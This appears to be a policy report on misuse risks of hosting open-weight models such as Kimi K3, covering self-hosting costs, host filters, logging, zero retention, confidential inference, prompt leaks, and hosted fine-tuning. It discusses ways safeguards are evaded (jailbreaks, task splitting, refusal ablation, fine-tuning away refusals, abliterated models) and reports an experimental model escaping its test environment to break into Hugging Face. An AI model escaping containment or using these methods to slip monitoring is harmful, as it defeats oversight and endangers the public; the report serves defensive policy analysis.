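An occasional user could instead rent machines for an hour or two. In Hyperstack's guide, preparing four machines, downloading and checking the weights, and starting the model took about 52 minutes and cost $55.46 before the user received any answers. After that, the machines cost $1.07 a minute. The same $55 would have bought 3.7 million output tokens from Moonshot. The downloaded weights are also lost when the customer gives up the machines, so the next session requires another download.

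Hyperstack's cluster was also slow. With four requests at a time, it produced about 50,000 tokens an hour, which cost roughly $1,270 per million tokens, or 85 times the endpoint's price. This is close to a worst case, because the H100 can't calculate directly with K3's four-bit weights, the four machines communicated over ordinary network cables, and Hyperstack had left speculative decoding off. Hyperstack recommends this arrangement for testing, where speed matters less.

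A heavy user gains little from an endpoint and may pay more than it would by self-hosting. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out processors and so has a reason to recommend self-hosting, says that self-hosting K3 saves money only at sustained high volume. It suggests that most teams use an API for K3 and self-host smaller models.

Many kinds of misuse need few enough tokens that the endpoint is cheaper than renting hardware. A scammer who wanted 2,000 short emails, at 500 tokens each including the model's reasoning, would need a million tokens, but could generate them with a smaller model on a laptop instead of K3. An attack that does need a model as capable as K3, such as a long search for software flaws, is likely to use many more tokens. Even so, 100 million output tokens would cost $1,500 from Moonshot, compared with $63,000 to rent the hardware for a month. The endpoint remains cheaper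 up to billions of tokens.

The comparison changes if a group needs to use K3 heavily for only a short time. Three days on eight B300s cost about $6,250 at the index price. That price would deter most lone individuals but not an organised criminal group with money, so the endpoint's savings matter most for people with fewer resources.

### Models that fit on a laptop

The same arithmetic gives much lower figures for a small model. Eight billion weights at four bits each take up 4 gigabytes, or about 5 with working memory. Solaiman and colleagues mention an eight-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 that runs on a personal computer. The owner has already paid for the computer, so the rent in the formula is zero and the only running cost is electricity.

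Software has removed most of the other difficulties. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a free program, in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first Llama models without expensive graphics processors (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). An ordinary processor can run a model tolerably well if the weights are small enough, because moving the weights from memory often takes longer than calculating with them. llama.cpp uses compressed weights, and at four bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights fits in a normal computer's memory. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs built on llama.cpp, let people download and run models without writing code.

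Someone whose laptop is too old can rent a single consumer graphics card. GPUTable's lowest price for an RTX 3090, which has ample memory for an eight-billion-parameter model, was about four cents an hour. An endpoint for a model of this size therefore saves a few cents and perhaps half an hour of setup.

That half hour may still matter to some people. Solaiman and colleagues point to apps that put a simple interface on image generators. People, including minors, have used these apps to make sexual images of others without their consent. Such an app offers more than an endpoint, because its makers designed it for one harmful purpose and advertised it, but an endpoint lets someone build one without owning processors. For small models, most of the misuse that hosting adds probably comes through products like these.

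Between the two extremes, self-hosting is affordable but not trivial. gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each. That is too much for most laptops, but it fits on one H100, which rented for $2.74 an hour in October. Anyone with a credit card and some experience of cloud computing could run the model for four hours for about $11.

An endpoint therefore removes the largest barriers for the most capable models. Misusers could easily run a small, weak model themselves, so hosting one adds little, but hosting K3 gives many of them access to a model they could not realistically have run.

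### What narrows the gap for large models

K3 already uses much of the compression available to it. Moonshot trained the model to work with weights stored in four bits, which take a quarter of the memory of the older 16-bit standard. NVIDIA (2026) released its own compressed version in August, ready to run on its processors, but aimed it at developers and companies that host models. Going well below four bits would save more memory, usually with some loss of quality. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The result can run on a laptop, but it is a different and generally weaker model.

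Hobbyists have run K3 without a data-centre processor. *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a home server that produces 3.11 tokens a second. It has two consumer graphics cards and keeps much of the model in Optane modules, a type of Intel memory that is slower than ordinary memory but holds more. Its builder made it 41% faster by moving nearly half the model into ordinary memory.

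At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than five minutes. Running nonstop, the server would produce about 270,000 tokens a day, for which Moonshot charges $4 through its endpoint. A patient person who wants a few answers that nobody else will see might accept this, but an agent that has to reason through hundreds of steps would be very slow. K3 can be self-hosted outside a data centre, as this machine shows, but it took an enthusiast to build it.

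Users can rent processors instead of buying them. Hyperstack bills by the minute, and Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its machines when the weights came out. Some services also set up the software. CoreWeave, for example, sells K3 as a ready-to-use dedicated deployment. This removes most of the need for skill, but the customer still pays for a whole machine.

The skill needed to self-host K3 is harder to judge. vLLM supported the model on the day the weights came out, and its team says that a single command starts it on eight B300s. But vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, also specifies which driver the machine must have, explains what to do when network hardware fails to register, and warns that two mismatched settings on AMD processors can corrupt the model's output without any error message. Someone who runs servers professionally could follow the guide, but most people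 who can write a dozen lines of code to call an endpoint could not do so without help.

They may now be able to get that help from a model. Moonshot says that K3 can work through long engineering tasks with little supervision and operate other programs from the command line, which is much of what setting up a server involves. A person could use a hosted model to set up a self-hosted one that nobody monitors. Self-hosting would then take less skill, though the user would still have to pay to rent the hardware.

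Subsidies can also reduce the rent. Solaiman and colleagues note that cloud companies often give new customers free credits, which malicious people can misuse. Hugging Face told the NTIA that subsidised computing can drastically increase access, including for uses that violate the spirit of a provider's terms but are hard to detect. The credits would have to be large to matter for K3, since $500 would last less than six hours on eight B300s at the index price. For a model that fits on one H100, $500 would last about a week.

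Cheaper processors would narrow the gap further, but hosts use the same processors and can lower their prices too. The break-even point depends on the ratio of rent to token price, so it stays the same if both halve, even though more people can then afford to self-host. For misuse, the absolute cost probably matters more than the ratio, because someone with $20 to spend can't self-host K3 for long at either $87 or $43 an hour.

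### Free access and the volume of use

Some endpoints are free. Solaiman and colleagues found in 2025 that most popular models were free to use, within limits, through a chat interface that the developer or another company ran. However much someone uses a free service, renting a machine would not be cheaper. But the host limits how much each person can use, so a free service helps occasional users much more than heavy ones.

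Free access to an API may also be temporary. Hetzner's *Open Weight AI Models* describes a free trial, begun in August 2026, of open-weight models through the German hosting company's API. The trial was popular enough that Hetzner turned it into a paid service, which it announced on 1 December. The service includes GLM-5.3, which had the best score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. Customers pay only for what they use and can set a spending limit.

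A free trial or free tier opens an endpoint to people who wouldn't pay even a few dollars or don't want to give a company their card details. Hugging Face wrote in its submission that the risks of closed models relative to open ones need reassessing when free or subsidised access lets people use the closed models on a larger scale. The same reasoning applies to a free endpoint for an open-weight model, because the subsidy increases the scale of use whether the weights are open or closed.

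Endpoints process a lot of text, even at minor hosts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts OpenRouter's traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, including closed models. Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments, received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, at most 0.3% of OpenRouter's traffic, in the month before OpenRouter disconnected it in November.

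Lee and colleagues observe that most users of large language models reach them through cloud APIs, even though they could run many models on their own machines. This fits the idea that many endpoint users would never self-host. It is weaker evidence about misusers, who have more reason than ordinary customers to put up with slow hardware and awkward software if it keeps their prompts private.

All of these figures measure how easy models are to use and how much people use them, not misuse. The same low prices attract programmers, students and companies, and nobody can tell from OpenRouter's total how much of it comes from people who mean harm. One token in 100,000 would be 250 million tokens a day, but that share is invented, and the real one could be far higher or lower. Damage also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of tokens. A fraud operation might use billions of tokens to steal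 modest sums, while a few thousand could be enough to help someone finish a working piece of malware.

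## What a host can see and stop

Every prompt to an endpoint passes through machines the host controls, so the host can interfere with misuse in ways nobody can with a downloaded copy. The controls apply in this order: sign-up and payment, a rate limit, a filter on the prompt, the model's own refusals, a filter on the answer, and then logging, review and account closure. A host can leave out any of these except the refusals, which come with the weights unless the host serves an altered copy.

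### Sign-up, payment and rate limits

An account ties a person's requests to one another and to an email address, a payment card or a company. This puts off people who don't want to be linked to what they are doing, and the host can close the account if it finds misuse. Requiring an account also shuts out honest people who have no card, and it is a problem for those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist collecting extremist propaganda. A host could demand an identity document, but each extra step sends some customers to a competitor that asks for less.

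Identity checks don't stop a thief with a stolen API key, because the thief looks to the host like the honest customer who created the key. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the company found two customers' keys exposed in logs after a break-in at its hosting service in November 2026, and revoked them.

Aggregators also weaken the checks. When a request comes through one, the host may see only the aggregator's account, not the user's. The aggregator knows who pays but may not keep the prompts. In that case, neither company can connect a suspicious series of prompts to a person unless they share information.

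A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens an account can use in a minute or a day, which helps against bulk misuse. Under a hypothetical limit of 100,000 tokens a day, a scammer generating 2,000 emails of 500 tokens each would need ten days. A company summarising its archives might hit the same limit within minutes, so a host has to give some customers higher limits. Users can get around a limit by spreading the work over several accounts, and the limit doesn't prevent misuse that needs only a few answers.

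### Filters and refusals

An input filter checks the prompt before the model reads it. The filter is typically a classifier, a small model that scores text for signs of harm, and the host blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Because harmful prompts are rare, even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are harmful, and that the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 90 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones. Even if the host cut the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1%, the filter would still block about 11 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

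Security workers are especially likely to trigger false alarms because they handle the same material as attackers. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes a 2026 case in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the logs, which contained malicious commands. The team used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

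Hugging Face explained that such safeguards can't distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. OpenMined, a non-profit developing technology for controlled data sharing, proposes that customers send verifiable evidence of who they are and where their material comes from, so a provider can make a narrow exception. The filter would then depend on a much stronger identity check than a card number.

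A filter for a narrow and clearly illegal category burdens honest users less. OpenRouter announced that from 27 October 2026 it would screen all requests for child sexual abuse material, including requests it had promised not to store. An aggregator's filter covers every host it routes requests to, even lax ones, but only for traffic sent through the aggregator.

People get past input filters by disguising what they want or by splitting a task into parts that each look innocent. Some misuse needs no disguise, such as a scammer's request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice.

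A prompt that passes the filter reaches the model, which may refuse it. Refusal training requires nothing from the host and works at any endpoint that serves the developer's weights unchanged, but it fails when a customer finds a jailbreak. Like a filter, it can inconvenience honest users, though the model may at least explain the refusal or offer a safer answer.

An output filter checks the model's answers. It can catch a jailbreak that the input filter missed, because the answer usually has to contain the harmful material in a usable form, however the customer worded the request. But hosts often send answers token by token, so the filter must either hold text back, which slows the service for everyone, or cut off an answer that the customer has already begun to read. The filter also fails when the material looks harmless by itself, as one part of a larger program might.

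### Kimi K3 through two hosts

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), conducted for Anzen Research, gives some idea of how much filters add to a model's own refusals. It tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, reached via OpenRouter, and through Together, which served the official weights without a filter.

One test was WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to 93.1% of them, which Agarwal attributes to a filter. K3 itself could answer most of the questions, because the audit reports its accuracy on the set as 88.9%, which would be impossible with so many answers missing.

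The test's designers meant the questions as a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, although Agarwal calls them benign. A filter that blocks them may be doing what Moonshot intended. A second test, XSTest, better shows how a filter affects honest users, because it includes both unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them.

| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Together, reasoning off |
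|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused or unanswered | 70% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused or unanswered | 98% | 86.5% |
| Attempts to persuade a user towards plainly harmful ends | 0% | 58% |

On XSTest, the filtered route stopped 11.5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts and 66 points more of the harmless ones. XSTest's harmless prompts are written to look dangerous, so the filter probably stopped a far smaller share of requests from Moonshot's ordinary customers.

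These results come from one auditor, and the two routes differed in more than the filter, because K3 reasoned before answering through Moonshot's service but not through Together. The empty answers suggest a filter, since a model that refuses normally returns a refusal message, but a reasoning model that uses up its token allowance can also return nothing. For the unsafe prompts and the persuasion test, either the filter or the reasoning could explain the difference. Agarwal had asked Moonshot for a response but had not received one when the audit was published on 10 August. The tests used single prompts without tools, so they provide little evidence about how K3 behaves as an agent.

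#### What refusals are worth without a filter

K3 usually refuses unsafe prompts sent through Together, but an abliterated copy would not. An ordinary endpoint therefore keeps a safeguard that a downloader can remove, even if the host adds none of its own.

The share of prompts refused overstates the share of harm prevented, however, because people can reword a prompt and try again. If each new wording had an independent 13.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be

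1 − 0.865ⁿ

That comes to 52% after five tries and 77% after ten, if each try is independent. Real attempts aren't, because a model may refuse every version of one request and answer every version of another. Some people would therefore succeed on the first try, while others never would.

K3 did fairly well against known jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, a fixed set of such prompts, it scored 0.048 (lower is better), close to GPT-4o's 0.053 and well below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.203. Because the prompts are fixed, the score doesn't measure how well K3 resists a determined person who adapts their prompts to it.

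The persuasion result is more concerning. When served through Together, K3 attempted 58% of the plainly harmful persuasion tasks, so a host that relied on refusals alone would stop only 42% of attempts at this kind of misuse. The invented example needs 60% to break even.

#### What one strict host achieves

Moonshot's filter prevents little harm overall if a blocked customer can send the same prompt to a host without a filter, such as Together. Biologists whose legitimate prompts are blocked can also switch hosts, so Moonshot may lose their business.

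If Moonshot was already using the filter before K3's weights came out on 27 July 2026, the filter could have made more difference then. After the release, it could have the same effect only if other hosts adopted it too.

### Logs, review and account closure

Besides filtering requests as they arrive, a host can keep logs and review them later. Logs can contain prompts, answers and metadata such as the account, the time and the number of tokens. OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions. For example, a customer might ask for a letter in a finance director's style, then for a description of how a firm approves payments, then for a notice about changed bank details. Each request could have an ordinary purpose, but together they look like preparation for fraud.

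Logs help only if somebody reviews them. In the invented filter example, 10,089 of every million prompts set off an alarm. At a minute each, one person would need 168 hours to read them, or about four working weeks. A host can use another model to sort the alarms, but that model also makes mistakes, and a human reviewer still has to read strangers' private text. Review fails when the reviewer doesn't know enough about a subject such as virology to recognise a dangerous question, or reads the question after the customer has finished.

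Closing an account is the last step, and it doesn't take back what the customer has already received. For an audit, Agarwal sent WMDP-bio questions and answers to OpenAI's models on 6 August and more biology material on 8 August. OpenAI revoked the key that day for "prohibitive biological use". Agarwal searched the logs and found no request that OpenAI had refused on that suspicion, so every answer had gone out before the key stopped working.

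OpenAI's models in this case were closed, but anyone who hosts open-weight models could act the same way, with the same risk of cutting off a safety researcher.

### What hosts promise to keep

A host can't review prompts it has promised not to store. Zero data retention (ZDR) means a host doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention* and Mistral's *Zero data retention* set very different conditions for it, and OpenRouter describes both its own policy and that of Google's Vertex service.

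| Company | Default | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | Stores no prompts or answers from open models; records metadata such as token counts | One interface, the Response API, keeps conversations for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off |
| Mistral | Customers must request zero retention | Only for eligible organisations, and only for calls that don't depend on stored history |
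| Google, for its own models on Vertex | Stores no prompts unless its classifiers flag them | Since 18 October 2026, may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days |
| OpenRouter | Stores no prompts or answers | May keep content if the customer asks, or if it suspects child abuse material |

Mistral and OpenAI offer zero retention to eligible customers, so both companies have some opportunity to learn who is asking for it. Fireworks AI gives it to everyone who uses an open model. A new customer it knows little about therefore gets the same privacy as an established business. Fireworks AI doesn't describe any screening in its retention policy, though zero retention wouldn't prevent it from filtering prompts while they are in memory.

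OpenRouter sorts the hosts it works with into three tiers. Hosts in the strictest tier don't routinely store anything. Others follow what OpenRouter calls Safety Retention, which lets them keep any prompt, flagged or not, but only to prevent abuse. The rest keep prompts for stated periods. When OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes the host stores prompts and trains on them.

The defaults also depend on the customer. If an enterprise customer asks for zero retention, OpenRouter uses only the strictest tier unless the customer chooses otherwise. For individuals who sign up online, it also uses Safety Retention hosts unless they exclude those in the settings. Customers with their own contract with a host can declare that it includes zero retention, and OpenRouter acts on the declaration without checking that the host complies.

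The developer of a closed model can keep some control even when another company sells access to it. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, tells its customers that Anthropic may run risk classifiers on what they send to Claude and keep prompts to deal with malicious use. Moonshot has no comparable access to K3 traffic on Together's servers. Every host of an open-weight model has to build or buy its own monitoring if it wants any.

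### Zero retention and later investigation

Under zero retention, a host can still check identities, limit usage and filter prompts as they pass, but it can't search past prompts and outputs. Suppose the police find an extortion letter and suspect that a model wrote it. A host with logs could search for the wording and identify the account, while a host without them might know only that an account used 40,000 tokens on a Tuesday night, which could be true of thousands of customers.

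A host that keeps no prompts also can't re-examine old traffic when it learns of a new misuse technique, or count the misusers its filters missed. Its clean record is therefore hard to interpret, because it would have little to report even if misuse were common. Strict privacy at mainstream hosts resembles that at abliteration.ai, which serves models that don't refuse requests and, according to its page *Zero Retention*, keeps only usage and billing data by default.

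OpenAI and Anthropic have tried different ways of limiting this loss for their closed models. OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs, but zero retention removes customers' content from them, apart from images and files in rare cases. OpenAI's staff can't review the removed content, and its existing safeguards for these customers judge each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to strengthen safeguards across interactions.

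Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that looks for patterns of misuse in related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined warning. Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later said it would let some customers keep the records on their own servers.

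A company hosting open-weight models could copy either approach, but it would compete with hosts that offer the same model with no retention. Anthropic could require 30-day retention because nobody else could offer Fable 5 on easier terms.

### Confidential inference

With zero retention, the host can read a prompt but promises not to keep it. Confidential inference is meant to prevent the host from reading it at all, by running the model in a trusted execution environment. Miller explains how customers can check this:

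1. The hardware produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code running inside the protected machine.
2. The customer's program compares the certificate with published fingerprints of the code. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only that machine can read it.
3. A program inside the machine decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model, which writes the answer.
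4. The answer goes back in encrypted form.

The host still knows which account paid, when it sent requests and roughly how much text it used. It could also put a filter inside the protected machine, since the machine can run any code the host publishes. But customers, including misusers, could then see how the filter works. If the machine also keeps no records, the host has nothing to search, even if it is willing to help and has a court order.

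The protection has failed in practice. Phala, which sells only confidential inference, left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard that the protection didn't cover. NEAR AI had its protection switched on, but the attacker entered through the software that served the model. That software was configured without an administrator password on a route that could run code, and a flaw in another program let outsiders reach that route. NEAR AI acknowledged that the intruder could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as the model processed them on one server.

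The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, flagged the missing password in August, three months before the attack, but missed the flaw that exposed that weakness. Miller says that apart from one audit of a shared component in 2025, no professionals have audited the software these companies use. None of the confidential hosts he knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in it. An intruder may therefore be able to read prompts that the host has made itself unable to investigate.

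### The case against watching

The privacy objection to host controls is that monitoring exposes many honest people to catch a few misusers. Prompts contain passwords, medical questions and company secrets, and anyone who can read them to look for misuse can also leak or steal them. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested how well AI services protect such material and published the results in November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

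From July to November, the Dragos team sent almost two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Nobody outside the test had any reason to know these secrets, so if someone opened a link or tried a key, the team could tell which prompt they had read.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were taking data from three hosts, none of which knew. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers'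 prompts, which the hosts were handling at the same time.

Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention instruction. That instruction can reduce the number of old prompts available to steal, but it doesn't stop an intruder from copying new ones as they arrive.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, who can turn on logging to read and keep the prompts. Some resellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. One Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

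Security monitoring can break a privacy promise. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said on 24 November that its monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and visited some of them automatically. Some of these requests were supposed to have zero retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders, and it turned the mechanism off on the routes it confirmed were affected.

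In response to Moore's findings, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. It is also adapting Moore's method for ongoing checks and looking for hosts that forward requests to other companies. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

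Dragos sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the use of planted keys is strong evidence that somebody read the prompts. Three is the minimum number of breaches, because a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys or opening the links would have gone unnoticed. The test doesn't show what share of hosts leak, or how much damage the thefts did to real customers.

Other incidents involved prompts that hosts had stored. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that, for software testing, Together had saved samples of customers' requests to three open-weight models. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential by mistake, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five of the planted secrets. Fireworks AI stores nothing from open models by default, but it had a security incident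 that exposed customer data and some chats with Notion's AI assistant, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*.

These cases are a strong reason not to keep every prompt, but a weaker reason not to filter prompts in memory or keep only suspicious ones for a limited time. In the invented filter example, a host that stored only flagged prompts would keep about 1% of its traffic, including 90 of the 100 harmful prompts. A thief who copied the stored prompts would get about 1% of the honest ones. The host would still miss people who spread their work over innocent-looking requests, and an intruder could still read new prompts as they came in.

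Honest users and misusers can both avoid monitoring and theft at the host by running the model at home. But the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting, Nvidia's $6,950 DGX Spark, has far too little memory for K3.

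## Hosted fine-tuning and endpoints without refusals

An ordinary endpoint serves a model as its developer released it, with its refusals intact. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune open-weight models on the host's processors, and others sell access to copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. Both services can remove a safeguard that the host would otherwise have without building it.

### How a fine-tuning API works

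Suppose an insurance company wants a model that answers questions about claims the way its best staff do. It writes several hundred questions with good answers and uploads them to the host. The host's software calculates the model's probability of producing each good answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After a few passes through the examples, the host saves the new weights. It can serve them at an endpoint reserved for the customer, where its filters and logs still work, or give the customer a copy, over which it has no more control than the developer has over the weights it released.

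Many customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Full-parameter training adjusts every weight. It can change the model more, but it needs far more memory, because the machine has to store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per weight. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, according to Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorists' use of AI. The memory needed is therefore

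1 trillion weights × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes

That would fill 56 Nvidia B300 processors, or seven servers, which would cost about $600 an hour at November's index price. Reinforcement learning needs even more hardware because the model has to generate answers during training. A program scores those answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Fireworks offers all this for Kimi K2.5, a later model in the K2 series. It announced full-parameter reinforcement learning as a private preview with a waiting list. The customer's program sends a few basic commands, such as those to calculate corrections, apply them and save the weights. Fireworks spreads the work over its processors and can load the result into an endpoint in another part of the world. The commands match those of Tinker, an interface that researchers already use for LoRA, so an existing Tinker program needs few changes.

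A customer can retrain a trillion-parameter model without owning or renting a cluster. A waiting list lets Fireworks check who its customers are before giving them access, though a company can also use one just to manage demand.

### What hosted training adds when the weights are open

A person with the weights, the hardware and the skill can make any change to an open-weight model that hosted training can. Hosted training makes the change cheaper and easier, and it lets the host see the training data.

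People who only want to remove a model's refusals have little reason to pay a host to do it. Hadley cites research from 2023 in which less than $200 of LoRA training on one graphics card cut a 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate to about 1%. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes Heretic, a free program that can now remove refusals in a few minutes. Copies with refusals already removed are also free to download.

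Hosted training could attract new entrants who want a model nobody has published, such as a very large one trained to imitate one bank's staff. They would still have to collect the bank's letters, turn them into training examples and judge whether the training had worked. These entrants would therefore be people with some skill but no access to a computing cluster, and they are probably much rarer than people who just want a model that doesn't refuse.

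#### Whether the host would notice

Thinking Machines considers hosted fine-tuning less risky than publishing weights, partly because the provider can monitor its customers. How much monitoring helps depends on whether the provider can recognise harmful training data. Halawi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a customer could train away a model's refusals with data that passed a host's checks. Davies and colleagues argued in 2025 that checking examples one at a time is fundamentally limited, because each example can look harmless on its own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists both papers as work on monitoring fine-tuning APIs.

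More recent results concern a second defence, models that resist harmful training the host fails to catch. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that the best defences added after a model's main training survived a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. A May 2026 paper by Kuo, Yadav and Smith, cited by Hadley, found that simple attacks can defeat fine-tuning defences for open-weight models. Hosts therefore can't rely on a model to resist harmful training that their data checks miss.

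Fireworks may see less through its fine-tuning service than it would if customers uploaded examples, because customers can keep the program that scores the model's answers on their own machines. Fireworks still has to process the text, but it doesn't need to see the scoring rule.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data for an ordinary product and serves it through an API. The training makes the model less likely to refuse, which benefits malicious users of the product. Inspecting the data wouldn't reveal the problem, but the host or the developer could find it by sending the finished model a standard set of harmful requests. This test requires few resources and should catch many accidental cases, though it's less reliable against a customer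 who expects it.

### Why removing refusals matters more in large models

Dombrowski and colleagues also measured how much refusal training reduces danger. The safety gap is their term for the difference between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. Their study covered five versions of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

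The researchers removed safeguards in two ways. They fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and they used refusal ablation, which finds an internal pattern associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Abliterated models get their name from this second technique. Ablation needs no training, and it did less damage to the models' answers to harmless questions than fine-tuning did.

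To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another model judge whether each answer complied. They measured knowledge separately, with multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP, the test that Agarwal used on Kimi K3. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

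The safety gap grew with model size. Removing refusals can have a larger effect on a large model than on a small one even when it works equally well on both, as these invented figures show.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without them | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 10% | 95% | 25.5 points |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 95% | 68 points |

This measure makes the small model look better than it is. WMDP's questions each have four answer choices, so guessing gets 25% right, and a score of 30% shows almost no knowledge of the material. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero changes the gaps to about 6 and 62 points.

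The distinction between willingness and knowledge also explains why *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) seems to contradict the study. Sokhansanj tested a selection of altered models from Hugging Face with requests about election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. Altered models complied with 74.1% of the unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unaltered ones. Size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. But Sokhansanj measured only compliance, and a small model may comply as often as a large one while giving much worse help.

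Choosing the right answer on a multiple-choice test is much easier than giving someone working instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous tasks with expert answers, but they knew of no set of such tasks and thought that publishing one could itself be risky. The models are also old, and the toolkit can't alter compressed models or ones spread over several servers, so it can't be used on Kimi K3. The trend probably continues in newer models, since larger ones still tend to know more.

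The trend means that people gain least from removing refusals from models they can easily run at home, and most from removing them from models that need a server. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", which disappears once somebody with enough hardware serves an altered model to others.

### The free supply on Hugging Face

People who want a model without refusals can download one of thousands for free instead of paying for an endpoint. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026. NPR had counted over 6,000 abliterated models in May, up from about 600 in 2024.

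Other counts differ because they use different search terms. Casper found about 7,000 in late 2025 by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Sokhansanj's search returned 8,608 repositories a few months earlier, but its terms included "roleplay", which many people use for fiction. The counts also include the same altered model at several levels of compression, so they don't add up to thousands of different models.

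More than half of the models Sokhansanj identified came in GGUF, a file format designed for home computers. Installation can be very easy. The page for huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated* gives a single command that runs the model through Ollama. To get the files from Hugging Face, a user has to log in and review conditions. These include a warning that the model has no default safety guarantees and a statement that its maker accepts no responsibility for the consequences. The login lets Hugging Face see which account downloaded the model, but not what anyone asked it afterwards.

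#### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face's content policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It's unclear whether that covers an abliterated model. Abliteration removes a model's refusals, including refusals to write malware, but the person who did it may have wanted the model for fiction or security work.

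In early October, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive hacking. It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same uploader, who says it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. It also left up a third altered GLM-5.3, from someone else, although the model's page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers say they have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and not the others. If the rule is based on a model's advertised purpose, the third model seems to break it as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. An uploader could also comply with such a rule by renaming the model without changing its weights.

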